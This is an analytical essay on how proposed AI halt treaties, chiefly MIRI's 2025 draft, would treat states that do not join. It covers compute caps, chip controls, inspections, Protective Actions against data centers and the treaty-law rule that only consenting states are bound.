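# Applying AI halt treaties to states that have not joined, and to their data centers

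## What a halt treaty would do, and who could be outside it

A halt treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would stop or cap the training of the most powerful AI systems and track the chips that such training needs. No halt treaty is in force, but existing drafts contain measures against states that never join, from refusing to sell them chips to striking their data centers. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. How seriously the measures conflict with this rule depends on what a halt treaty controls and on which states, companies and buildings would fall outside it.

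### Chips, operations and the cap

Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data. Each pass over the data adjusts the billions of internal numbers that determine how the system behaves. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use AI chips, which carry out many operations in parallel. They house thousands of these chips in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast links between chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format.

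The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect that superintelligence, if anyone builds it with present methods, will lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers already exceed this cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a figure of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. MIRI set the cap low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year.

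Enforcing a cap on operations requires knowing where the chips are, so each party would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into a declared and inspected facility. Each party would also update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they are installed.

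The figure of 16 follows from the cap. A run of *C* operations takes *C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds, where *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the speed each one sustains. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization, which halves it, so *r* is about 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table repeats this calculation for larger clusters and gives Scher and colleagues' guess at how hard each would be to find.

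| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard somewhere below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Easy |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying because the chips would cost around $31 million at the 2025 price, which almost any government could pay, and intelligence services might not notice them. A run that passes the cap would still be a long way from superintelligence, and the drafters set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, but the run would break the treaty's main rule.

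### Why one outside project could defeat the treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If that is the danger, it does not matter where the system runs, and a halt that covers only the cautious states lets the next most advanced developer take the lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years. These 2025 estimates cover only how quickly rivals would reach the existing frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

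This standard is much stricter than the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had to meet. Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and it has lasted even though three nuclear-armed states never joined (India, Pakistan and Israel) and one left (North Korea). On its drafters' premises, a halt treaty could not survive a comparable record, because they equate a single superintelligence built by an outsider with a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is distant, or that its builders could control it, will see an outside project as ordinary competition, and most of the case for extraordinary measures against non-parties then no longer applies.

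Very few states could mount such a project, which is a reason to be less alarmed than the drafters are. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, the United States and China account for nearly all the training computation of notable models as of August 2026. The drafters partly agree, since they believe a determined coalition led by those two powers could draw in or suppress every other developer.

The number of non-party states that matter depends on the threshold and on how long the halt has lasted. Dozens of states could afford to breach the cap, but hardly any could match the frontier companies, which use hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. More states would matter if the halt lasted for decades, as it might under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and their draft restricts research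 to stop that fall. The restriction would not bind researchers in non-party states. If they alone kept up the historical rate for five years, they would need about 1/240 of the computation they need today. They probably could not keep it up, because the rate reflects the work of large, rich laboratories, but the view that few states matter is still strongest in the first years of a halt.

### Where the computing capacity lies

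Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that some 16 million were in operation. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of frontier AI capacity, China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and everyone else 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures capacity in electrical power, derives a share of about 11 percent for China from Epoch AI's data. None of these figures is an official count, and the gap between the two estimates for China suggests how rough they are. Even so, 5 percent of the 16 million in operation is 800,000 H100-equivalents, spread across all the states outside the United States, China and the European Union.

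Ownership by company is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds a quarter of the total by its estimate, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. The owners are often not the users. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. MUFG's shares are based on control, so chips in an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi may well count as American.

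New data center capacity is going to more places. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates (5 gigawatts), India (5), South Korea (4), Canada (3.6), Saudi Arabia (3.5) and Brazil (2.5), nearly 24 gigawatts in all. It expects the world outside the United States, China and Europe to hold around 11 percent of capacity by the end of the decade. Announcing a project takes little commitment, and some of these data centers will never open. The Gulf plans look firmer than most. State-backed entities are behind them (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*), and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places to build, mainly because operators can get power there quickly.

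A halt treaty would not work without both the United States and China, but the absence of some states with fewer chips would also weaken it. Taiwan matters because its company TSMC fabricates most AI chips, the Netherlands because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses, and South Korea because its firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India are building their own computing capacity. Malaysia and Singapore host data centers where foreign companies, including Chinese ones, can rent computing capacity.

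### Four ways to be a non-party

States usually join a treaty in two steps. When a state signs, it endorses the text, signals that it means to join, and takes on a limited duty not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. When it ratifies, normally after domestic approval, it consents to be bound. A state that missed the signing period can join in one step by accession. The obligations begin once the treaty is in force, which may require ratification by a set number of states or by certain named states. A party can leave on the terms the treaty sets; the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. MIRI's summary uses "signatories" to mean parties, but a signatory that never ratifies is a non-party.

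States that refuse outright are the plainest case, as India, Pakistan and Israel are for the NPT. They have broken no promise.

States that sign a treaty but do not ratify it can remain between member and outsider for decades. The United States and China, the two governments that would have to lead a halt, both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

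A state that withdraws is more dangerous than one that never joined, because it may keep what it gained as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The MIRI draft lets the treaty's bodies use the 12-month notice period to make sure that a departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it requires that state to cooperate. A refusal to cooperate would be a matter for enforcement.

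Taiwan is the one important case of an outsider that might be willing to join but could not. The UN has treated Beijing as China's only representative since 1971, and treaties open to states generally leave Taiwan no way to sign. Scher and colleagues propose copying the nuclear arrangement. They note that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but declares itself bound by its principles, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the government in Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970, before it lost the UN seat, and the inspections continued from that obligation. Taiwan has no such earlier obligation on AI chips. The inspectors would also report to a different body. The MIRI draft places its technical body under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States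 and China, each with a veto, so Taipei would have to open its most valuable factories to an agency that Beijing half controls. Beijing would have to accept an arrangement that treats Taiwan as something close to a separate party.

The MIRI draft opens as an agreement between two states, so at first every other country would be a non-party, including close allies that nobody had yet asked to join. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a more conventional design with a 15-seat council and a conference of all parties.

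### Data centers that do not fit the sorting

These categories classify states, but a data center can be located in one state, have an owner from another and a user from a third. Under the MIRI draft, each party is responsible for its own conduct and for any entity "within its jurisdiction", so which party must answer for a data center depends almost entirely on how that phrase is interpreted.

Suppose an American company owns a data center in a Gulf state outside the treaty. American law can forbid the company to train above the cap anywhere, but the United States cannot send inspectors into the building without the host's consent or stop the host from seizing the chips. Current American chip policy relies heavily on ownership. The export rule of November 16, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with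 headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing would probably not accept American ownership as an assurance in a treaty whose drafters assume that neither power trusts the other. For verification, the site is therefore outside the treaty, even though the treaty covers its owner.

The reverse case, a data center in a party state with a tenant from a non-party state, is easier. The host state has jurisdiction over the building and must declare the cluster, admit inspectors and forbid runs above the cap, whoever the tenant is. The tenant could try to spread a run over several providers, but the draft treats chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster. The remaining policy question is whether a state that accepts none of the treaty's duties should have access to this computing capacity at all. The earlier draft would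 have denied it access.

A data center on the high seas or in orbit has no host state. The law of the sea puts a ship on the high seas under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps a space object under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. An operator could therefore register its ship or satellite in a state that has not joined the halt treaty, much as shipowners choose flags now, though a party could still regulate its own companies aboard. The draft probably rules out such sites for parties, because it requires that inspectors can physically reach every cluster. It suggests a test of being within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, which a satellite or a ship far enough out would not meet.

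### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are not negotiating a halt. The nearest thing is a channel between the United States and China, which would have to lead a halt. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in that the US text uses "Super Intelligence" for AI. The next exchange is due by November in the US text and in November in the Chinese one.

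The export rule of November 16 also aimed to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in third countries' data centers, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want reasonable AI rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. On the same trip he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human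 control and also pressed Trump over Taiwan. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not make clear whether the dialogue held its promised session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

MIRI's researchers sketched a staged path to their treaty, and the September channel resembles one of its early steps, secure lines between senior officials. The channel came without the steps meant to precede or accompany it, such as domestic tracking of chips and advance notice of large training runs. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow interviewed in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, however, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but she is only one member,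 and Congress has passed no such measure.

Wider multilateral talks have not taken up a halt either. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, but said the aim was "not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Eighteen heads of state and government have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement of principles.

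Talks on autonomous weapons began more than a decade ago, but states could not agree to start negotiating binding rules when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November. The United States and others blocked a negotiating mandate, and the parties agreed to keep talking, according to a Japanese newspaper report, *「殺人ロボット」足止めならず 通常兵器巡り１２８カ国会議 規制導入への交渉不合意* (小川, 2026). Scher and colleagues cite the same convention, which banned blinding laser weapons, as their precedent for prohibiting a technology before anyone uses it.

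## What the drafts say about states that do not join

In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the largest clusters, cap the computation anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track every AI chip sold. He addressed countries outside the agreement in one sentence, which said that if intelligence showed one of them building a cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to prevent large runs.

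Yudkowsky's opinion article, which can't be expected to work as a legal text, goes straight from tracking chips to bombing. It includes no export rule for states that do not join, no sanctions, and nobody responsible for judging whether the intelligence is right. MIRI's draft treaty, two and a half years later, adds most of what is missing and keeps the airstrike as the final step.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) goes almost as far in the other direction, with few consequences for states that do not join. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the threshold MIRI later chose, and its operative articles put the duties on "each State Party". The ban covers possession and use, so a company in a party state could not lawfully run a model that a non-party had trained above the cap. Parties must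 also report anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, and the clause does not limit this to their own territory. The draft has no other measures against non-parties. It does not restrict chip exports, so a party could sell a non-party 100,000 H100s without breaking the treaty. It also promises to share the benefits of safe AI globally, which includes states that do not join.

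This approach raises no legal difficulty, because the treaty places no obligations on a state that refuses to join. But if an outside project continues past the cap, the parties' only recourse is to report it to the Security Council, which may not act.

Miotti borrowed principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another proposal from 2023. ControlAI, the campaign group he went on to lead, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, a policy plan for holding off superintelligence for 20 years. It sketches an international treaty and its institutions but does not set out treaty articles. MIRI's researchers drafted treaty articles, including several on states outside the treaty.

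### Two versions and two councils

The earlier version of the MIRI draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025. The later version is an appendix to the November paper by Scher and colleagues. The articles on non-parties have nearly the same wording in both. In the book version, the drafters warn that they are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues omit this warning from the November introduction but still ask for negotiation and expert review. Their conference version, published in July 2026, contains the main argument and refers readers to the full paper for the articles.

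The two versions differ most in who runs the treaty. The book version has an Executive Council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold fixed seats, the parties elect the other ten by region for two-year terms, and nearly every decision passes by majority, with no veto. A conference of all parties decides overall policy. The November council starts with only the United States and China and may add members later. It acts by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the technical body that administers the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council matches where power over AI lies and can change the rules faster.

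A state that joined under the November version would be accepting rules that two other governments could rewrite, because an amendment takes effect once the council agrees to it and ordinary parties can only make recommendations. Under the book version, any party could block an amendment. In the 2026 text, Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements to join, with sanctions in reserve.

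The design also matters to states that stay out, because the council reviews what parties do to them. If the United States disabled a non-party's data center on bad evidence, the book version would let eight of the 15 members find the action unnecessary and reprimand the United States. The November version would presumably require American agreement for the same finding, since neither version makes a member abstain when the council reviews that member's conduct.

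A friendly great power would offer a non-party little protection. China could veto a joint inspection of the non-party or a call for sanctions against it, but not an attack, because Article XII lets any party act without asking the council. China would also have promised not to retaliate.

### What a non-party may own, train and buy

In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence or allow others to develop it on its territory. Each party also "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to prevent such development in non-party states, though the draft does not define "reasonable". A party can meet this duty by doing nothing, but it cannot be neutral in the usual sense. Closing its airspace to another party's bombers, or selling air defenses to their target, would arguably impede the measure.

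Under the same article, only parties may "own or operate" AI chips and chipmaking capacity that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It denies non-parties this right "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Owners in party states have 120 days to bring their clusters under inspection and can then keep them. The draft has no deadline, buy-out or handover procedure for a non-party that already owns thousands of chips. It also has no exemption for non-parties with only a few chips, since the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is in Article V, which covers clusters in party states.

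The draft is less clear about renting chips. A company from a non-party state that rents chips in a party state arguably operates them, which Article I would forbid. But in their notes on Article VI, the drafters accept that the draft does not stop outsiders from renting, because inspectors would be watching those chips. They mention that parties could add a ban on renting, or on access to AI models over the internet.

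Under a definition in Article II, the parties must assume that an AI project aims at superintelligence if the technical body has not authorized it and it exceeds the limits in Article IV. This presumption is reasonable for a party, which could have asked for permission and did not. A non-party cannot ask, because the reporting and approval procedures in Article IV are for parties. Its projects are therefore always unauthorized, and whether the presumption applies depends only on the size of the training run.

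The training runs covered can be small. Besides capping new models at 10^24 FLOP, Article IV limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. On the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a thousand H100-equivalents get through 10^23 operations in about 28 hours. If a hospital group in a non-party state spent a day and a half adapting a freely available model on that hardware, the treaty would presume it was trying to build superintelligence, and the draft offers no way to rebut the presumption. The technical body can make exceptions for medicine and other safe uses, but they come with its oversight, which a non-party has not accepted. If the head of the technical body sees a security risk, he or she can also lower the limits at once for 30 days, before the council confirms the change, and no clause requires anyone to tell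 non-parties.

Under Article VI, AI chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-party states, or to companies located in them, have a presumption of denial. The draft sets no test for overcoming the presumption of denial.

Chipmaking machines are under tighter control, even between parties. A party that wants to buy them has no presumption in its favor, and in the November version it needs the consent of both the United States and China. The drafters reason that chips last only a few years, but a state that joined, built a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making them for much longer. The November version also lets the council limit the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them before leaving.

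Non-parties would also lose unrestricted access to chips that have little to do with AI. The draft classifies any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or finer as advanced, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Parties may trade ordinary advanced chips freely among themselves, but they need the technical body's authorization to sell them to a non-party, and the draft sets no criteria for granting it. A non-party's imports of everyday electronics components would therefore depend on an institution in which it has no vote. Smuggling and domestic production would limit the effect of these restrictions.

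Taiwan fits these rules badly. The drafters hope that Taipei will declare itself bound without becoming a party. As the text stands, TSMC would then be outside any party state, so its purchases of ASML machines would face a presumption of denial. The rule against selling chips to other non-parties would not apply to TSMC, because that rule restricts only parties. Treating Taiwan as part of China would avoid both results but would concede Beijing's claim. A special agreement could solve the problem, but the parties would need it from the first day, since TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Article VI also provides that AI chip production "will be halted" wherever monitoring is not in place. That sentence does not specify who would halt it, and it is not limited to factories in party states.

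### Surveillance and inspections

Under Article X, parties detect violations mainly through national technical means, an arms control term for satellites, intercepted signals and other ways of watching a country from outside. The draft's definition includes cyber capabilities. Parties must not interfere with one another's surveillance or hide things from it, but non-parties have no such duty.

The parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-party countries and to support other parties' surveillance of them. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for not requiring this. Requiring the technical body to have its own intelligence service would be unprecedented, and any state that feared superintelligence would be spying on outsiders anyway. The second reason is persuasive for the United States and China, which have the satellites. A small party would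 depend on whatever the large ones chose to share, and in the November version the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China but not to the other parties.

People inside a non-party's project are another source of information. The whistleblower clauses protect anyone who reports activities that seriously risk human extinction, including undeclared data centers, and parties must offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. An engineer could therefore report a non-party's cluster and move to a party state, but would have to leave before reporting it, because the promise not to retaliate binds only parties.

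Article X also provides for short-notice inspections, and it does not keep parties and non-parties apart. The council may request information from non-parties, which is unobjectionable. But any country containing a suspected site must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and the clause does not limit this duty to parties. Officials from a party may also search people and vehicles leaving the site, which they could hardly do in a non-party state without the host's permission or an armed force. The safeguards cover only parties, which may approve the inspection team and need not accept more than 20 inspections a year. Article X takes the inspection mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows such inspections only in the territory of its own parties or in places they control.

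### Protective Actions

Article XII permits what the draft calls Protective Actions, which are measures, from cyber operations to military strikes, against superintelligence projects. It invokes the right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting pre-emptively. This assertion does not settle whether international law permits such action.

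A party may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first. These measures are only examples, so a party need not go to the Security Council, and none of them is required in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since the article describes superintelligence as a fast-moving threat, a government that wanted to act quickly could claim this exception in almost any case.

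The permitted measures include sabotage by cyber operation, seizure of chip clusters, and military action to destroy AI hardware or disable particular facilities. The drafters added limits that most governments leave unstated when they use force:

- The acting party must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical", though this is subject to the needs of the mission.
- It may not use the action to take territory, change a regime or extract resources.
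- It must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the targets, sets the conditions for stopping and commits it to stop once they are met. It may delay publication for security reasons.
- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the acting party itself decides that the threat has passed.

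The condition about giving up the chips is the closest thing in the article to an offer to the non-party, because it gives a government under attack a definite way to end the attack.

Parties also promise one another not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, an act of aggression or a reason for reprisals or sanctions. If one party struck a non-party that had a defense pact with another party, the ally would have to break either the pact or the treaty. The non-party, having made no such promise, would remain free to respond.

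*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says a treaty could leave all this implicit, as similar agreements often do. The drafters spelled it out because they think deterrence works better when states know the consequences, and because written rules make abuse easier to identify. They also describe the ability to own and make chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. For a state that already has chips, a large part of the benefit of joining is that the other parties will not attack it.

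### Violating articles that a state never accepted

Article XII applies to an actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", that pursues superintelligence "in violation of" Article I, IV, V, VI, VII or VIII. The obligations in those articles are nearly all promises by "each Party" or prohibitions on what a party may do. A state that never joined has accepted none of them, so it cannot violate them. On a literal reading, no non-party could meet the condition, and the words "or a non-Party" would have no effect.

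The drafters plainly did not intend this. A more sympathetic reading, in which the phrase covers conduct that would violate those articles if the state were a party, is too broad. Article V requires states to declare their clusters, and Article VII requires them to accept continuous inspection. Once the 120 days for declarations had passed, every non-party with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would meet neither requirement, because it had declared nothing and admitted no inspectors. The condition would no longer exclude anyone. A university computing center would be safe only as long as its work was not "aimed at" superintelligence, and Article II assumes that any run exceeding the limits has that aim.

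Article XV avoids the problem for states that have withdrawn. It keeps them subject to Protective Actions where credible evidence points to activities aimed at superintelligence, and it does not mention a violation. Article XII could use the same words, preferably with a figure in FLOP added. That would remove the contradiction, although no wording can create an obligation for a state without its consent.

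### A procedure for parties only

Under Article XI, a party with a concern about another party notifies it and informs the council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the council can share information, commission technical work and hold closed meetings before it decides whether a violation occurred. It can then order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

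Nobody has to notify a non-party, wait for its explanation or show it the evidence. It may learn of the accusation from the public statement that accompanies the attack. Afterwards, only a party can complain that another party misused Protective Actions, so the target would have to persuade a party to take up its case. The council reviews each action, but the article gives the target no right to be heard and no compensation if the council finds that the attack was a mistake.

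Many treaties, like Miotti's draft, limit their dispute procedures to parties. This is usually harmless because the treaties authorize no action against non-parties. The MIRI draft does authorize force against non-parties, so excluding them from its dispute procedure matters much more. Even parties are not fully protected, because Article XII does not require the acting party to wait for the council. The drafters say they kept the deadlines short in the hope that parties would wait.

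A consistent rule would give non-parties the same five days' notice that the draft gives parties, with the emergency exception already in Article XII. The council could deliver this notice through its power to request information from non-parties. One argument against notifying non-parties is that a warning would give them time to disperse their chips or rush to finish, since a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents can pass the cap in under three hours. But a cheating party could move just as fast, and the draft still gives it five days.

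### States that withdraw

Under Article XV, a party that wants to leave remains bound during its 12-month notice period, so Article XII's reference to violations clearly applies to it. During that year it must move all its covered clusters, and assets such as equipment for making advanced chips, out of its territory into approved custody, or make them permanently inoperable. Because of the 28-nanometer definition, a country with a chip industry would lose far more than its AI capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

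The drafts suggest, but do not require, that the United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's clusters, or that parties could keep important equipment in other countries, where it could be confiscated. The November version lists remote deactivation by the council among the possible methods for verifying how chips are used, so a departing state's chips might stop working before it had moved them.

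These terms are harsher than the ones for a state that never joins. Such a state cannot buy more chips and risks attack if it trains above the limits, but no article requires it to dismantle what it has. A government that had a large cluster and doubted the treaty would last could reasonably decide that staying out was safer than joining and having to leave. The drafters wanted high barriers to withdrawal because one departure might set off others, but those barriers may also discourage some states from joining.

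### The texts side by side

The table shows how each text treats states outside the agreement.

| Measure | Yudkowsky's article, 2023 | Miotti, 2023 | Book version, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning AI chips | Large clusters shut down everywhere | No rule | Parties only | Parties only |
| Buying AI chips | Every sale tracked | No rule | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
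| Buying chipmaking machines | No rule | No rule | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Renting chips in party states | No rule | No rule | Allowed under monitoring, according to the notes | Allowed under monitoring, according to the notes |
| Surveillance | Intelligence on clusters abroad | Suspects reported to the Security Council | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Sanctions | No rule | No rule | Normally before force | Normally before force |
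| Sabotage and military strikes | Airstrikes | None | Any party, as a last resort | Any party, as a last resort |
| Accused non-party's right to reply | None | No measures to answer | None | None |
| Review of the measures | None | No measures to review | 15-member council, by majority | United States and China, by consensus |

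## The rule that a treaty binds only its parties

Article XII of the MIRI draft would let parties act against states for violating articles that those states never accepted. The rule against this, one of the oldest in treaty law, is now set out in Articles 34 to 38 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States, France and India are not parties to the Convention, but courts and governments generally treat these articles as customary law, so the rule covers those countries too. The Convention calls a non-party a third State.

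- Under Article 34, a third State gets neither duties nor rights from a treaty "without its consent".
- Under Article 35, a provision puts an obligation on a third State only if the parties intend it to and the third State "expressly accepts that obligation in writing".
- Under Article 36, a provision gives a third State a right if the parties intend it to and the third State assents. The law presumes assent until the state indicates otherwise, and a state that uses the right must respect the conditions attached to it.
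- Under Article 37, the parties need the third State's consent to change or cancel its obligation, unless they and the third State agreed otherwise. They may change or cancel its right, unless they meant the right to be irrevocable without its consent.
- Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind a third State "as a customary rule of international law, recognized as such".

An outsider can therefore acquire a benefit by staying silent, but it takes on a burden only by accepting it expressly.

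### The free zones around Geneva

The leading case predates the Convention and shows how closely a court will read a non-party's acceptance of a treaty provision. The 1815 treaties that ended the Napoleonic Wars obliged France to keep its customs posts some distance behind the frontier near Geneva, so that French duties did not cut the city off from the surrounding countryside. Sardinia accepted a similar zone in 1816, on land that France acquired in 1860. By 1919 France considered the zones obsolete. It had the victorious powers state in Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles that the old provisions were "no longer consistent with present conditions" and that France and Switzerland should agree on a new status for the zones.

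Switzerland was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles. France had asked for its agreement to Article 435 beforehand, and the Swiss government gave it, with reservations, in a note of May 5, 1919. Switzerland did not agree to abolish the free zones, and it wanted the 1815 provisions to stay in force until the two countries had made a new arrangement. France moved its customs line to the frontier in 1923 anyway. In *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Switzerland by six votes to five. It held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it in the note.

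The judges also thought that a treaty could give a right to an outsider, but warned against lightly presuming that states had meant to do so. This caution matters for the limits that Article XII of the MIRI draft puts on Protective Actions, such as the ban on annexation. A non-party under attack would want to invoke those limits as its own rights under Article 36 of the Convention. It would probably fail, because the draft lets only parties complain about misuse, which suggests that the drafters meant the limits as promises among the parties. One sentence extending the limits to any affected state would fix this.

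### Duties, refusals and permissions

A treaty can impose a duty on a state that has not joined, withhold something from it, or authorize the parties to act against it. Of these, Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out only imposing a duty.

States have no general right to buy AI chips, so parties to a halt treaty can agree not to sell them to an outsider without violating its rights. The exception is when another agreement, such as a trade treaty with one of the parties, promised the outsider access. In that case, the party that made the promise cannot use the halt treaty as a defense. Under Article 30 of the Convention, when two treaties on the same subject conflict and one state has joined both but the other has joined only one, the treaty they share governs their relations.

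An authorization to use force works differently. If the United States and China agree that either may disable a data center in a third country, China gives up its right to object to an American strike, but the United States gains no defense against the third country, which never agreed to it. The strike must be justified under law that also binds the target, chiefly the UN Charter. If Article XII did authorize aggression, the whole treaty could also be void, including the training cap and the chip register. Article 53 of the Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and the ban on aggression is the standard example of such a norm. Article 44 does not let the parties save the rest of the treaty by removing the offending clause.

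Article I of the MIRI draft combines all three effects in one sentence, which allows only parties to "own or operate" certain AI chips. Suppose that Brazil stayed out of the treaty and a Brazilian company kept 5,000 H100s. The sentence imposes no duty on Brazil, so Brazil breaks no rule by letting the company keep them. The sentence works as a refusal, but Article VI already achieves this by restricting what parties may sell. As a permission to seize or destroy the chips, it adds nothing to Article XII and, like that article, needs a justification elsewhere.

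The drafters could get most of what they want by placing the obligation on parties, for example by forbidding them to supply, finance or service a non-party's large clusters. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 takes this approach. Its parties undertake to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, so that nobody acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles. The obligation binds only the parties, and the reference to the Charter limits what they may do to outsiders. The MIRI draft obliges parties to assist or not impede "reasonable measures" against non-party projects, but sets no such limit.

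### Consent in writing

Security Council decisions can bind a state that has not joined a halt treaty, because every UN member agreed in the Charter to carry them out. Such a state can also be bound by accepting a rule, through customary law, or through a duty it already has.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, explained in its commentary on Article 35 that an outside state's acceptance is in effect a second agreement, between that state and the parties. A government can also bind itself by a public promise. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the ICJ held that France was legally bound by its statements that it would end atmospheric tests, although it had made them to the world at large and not in any treaty.

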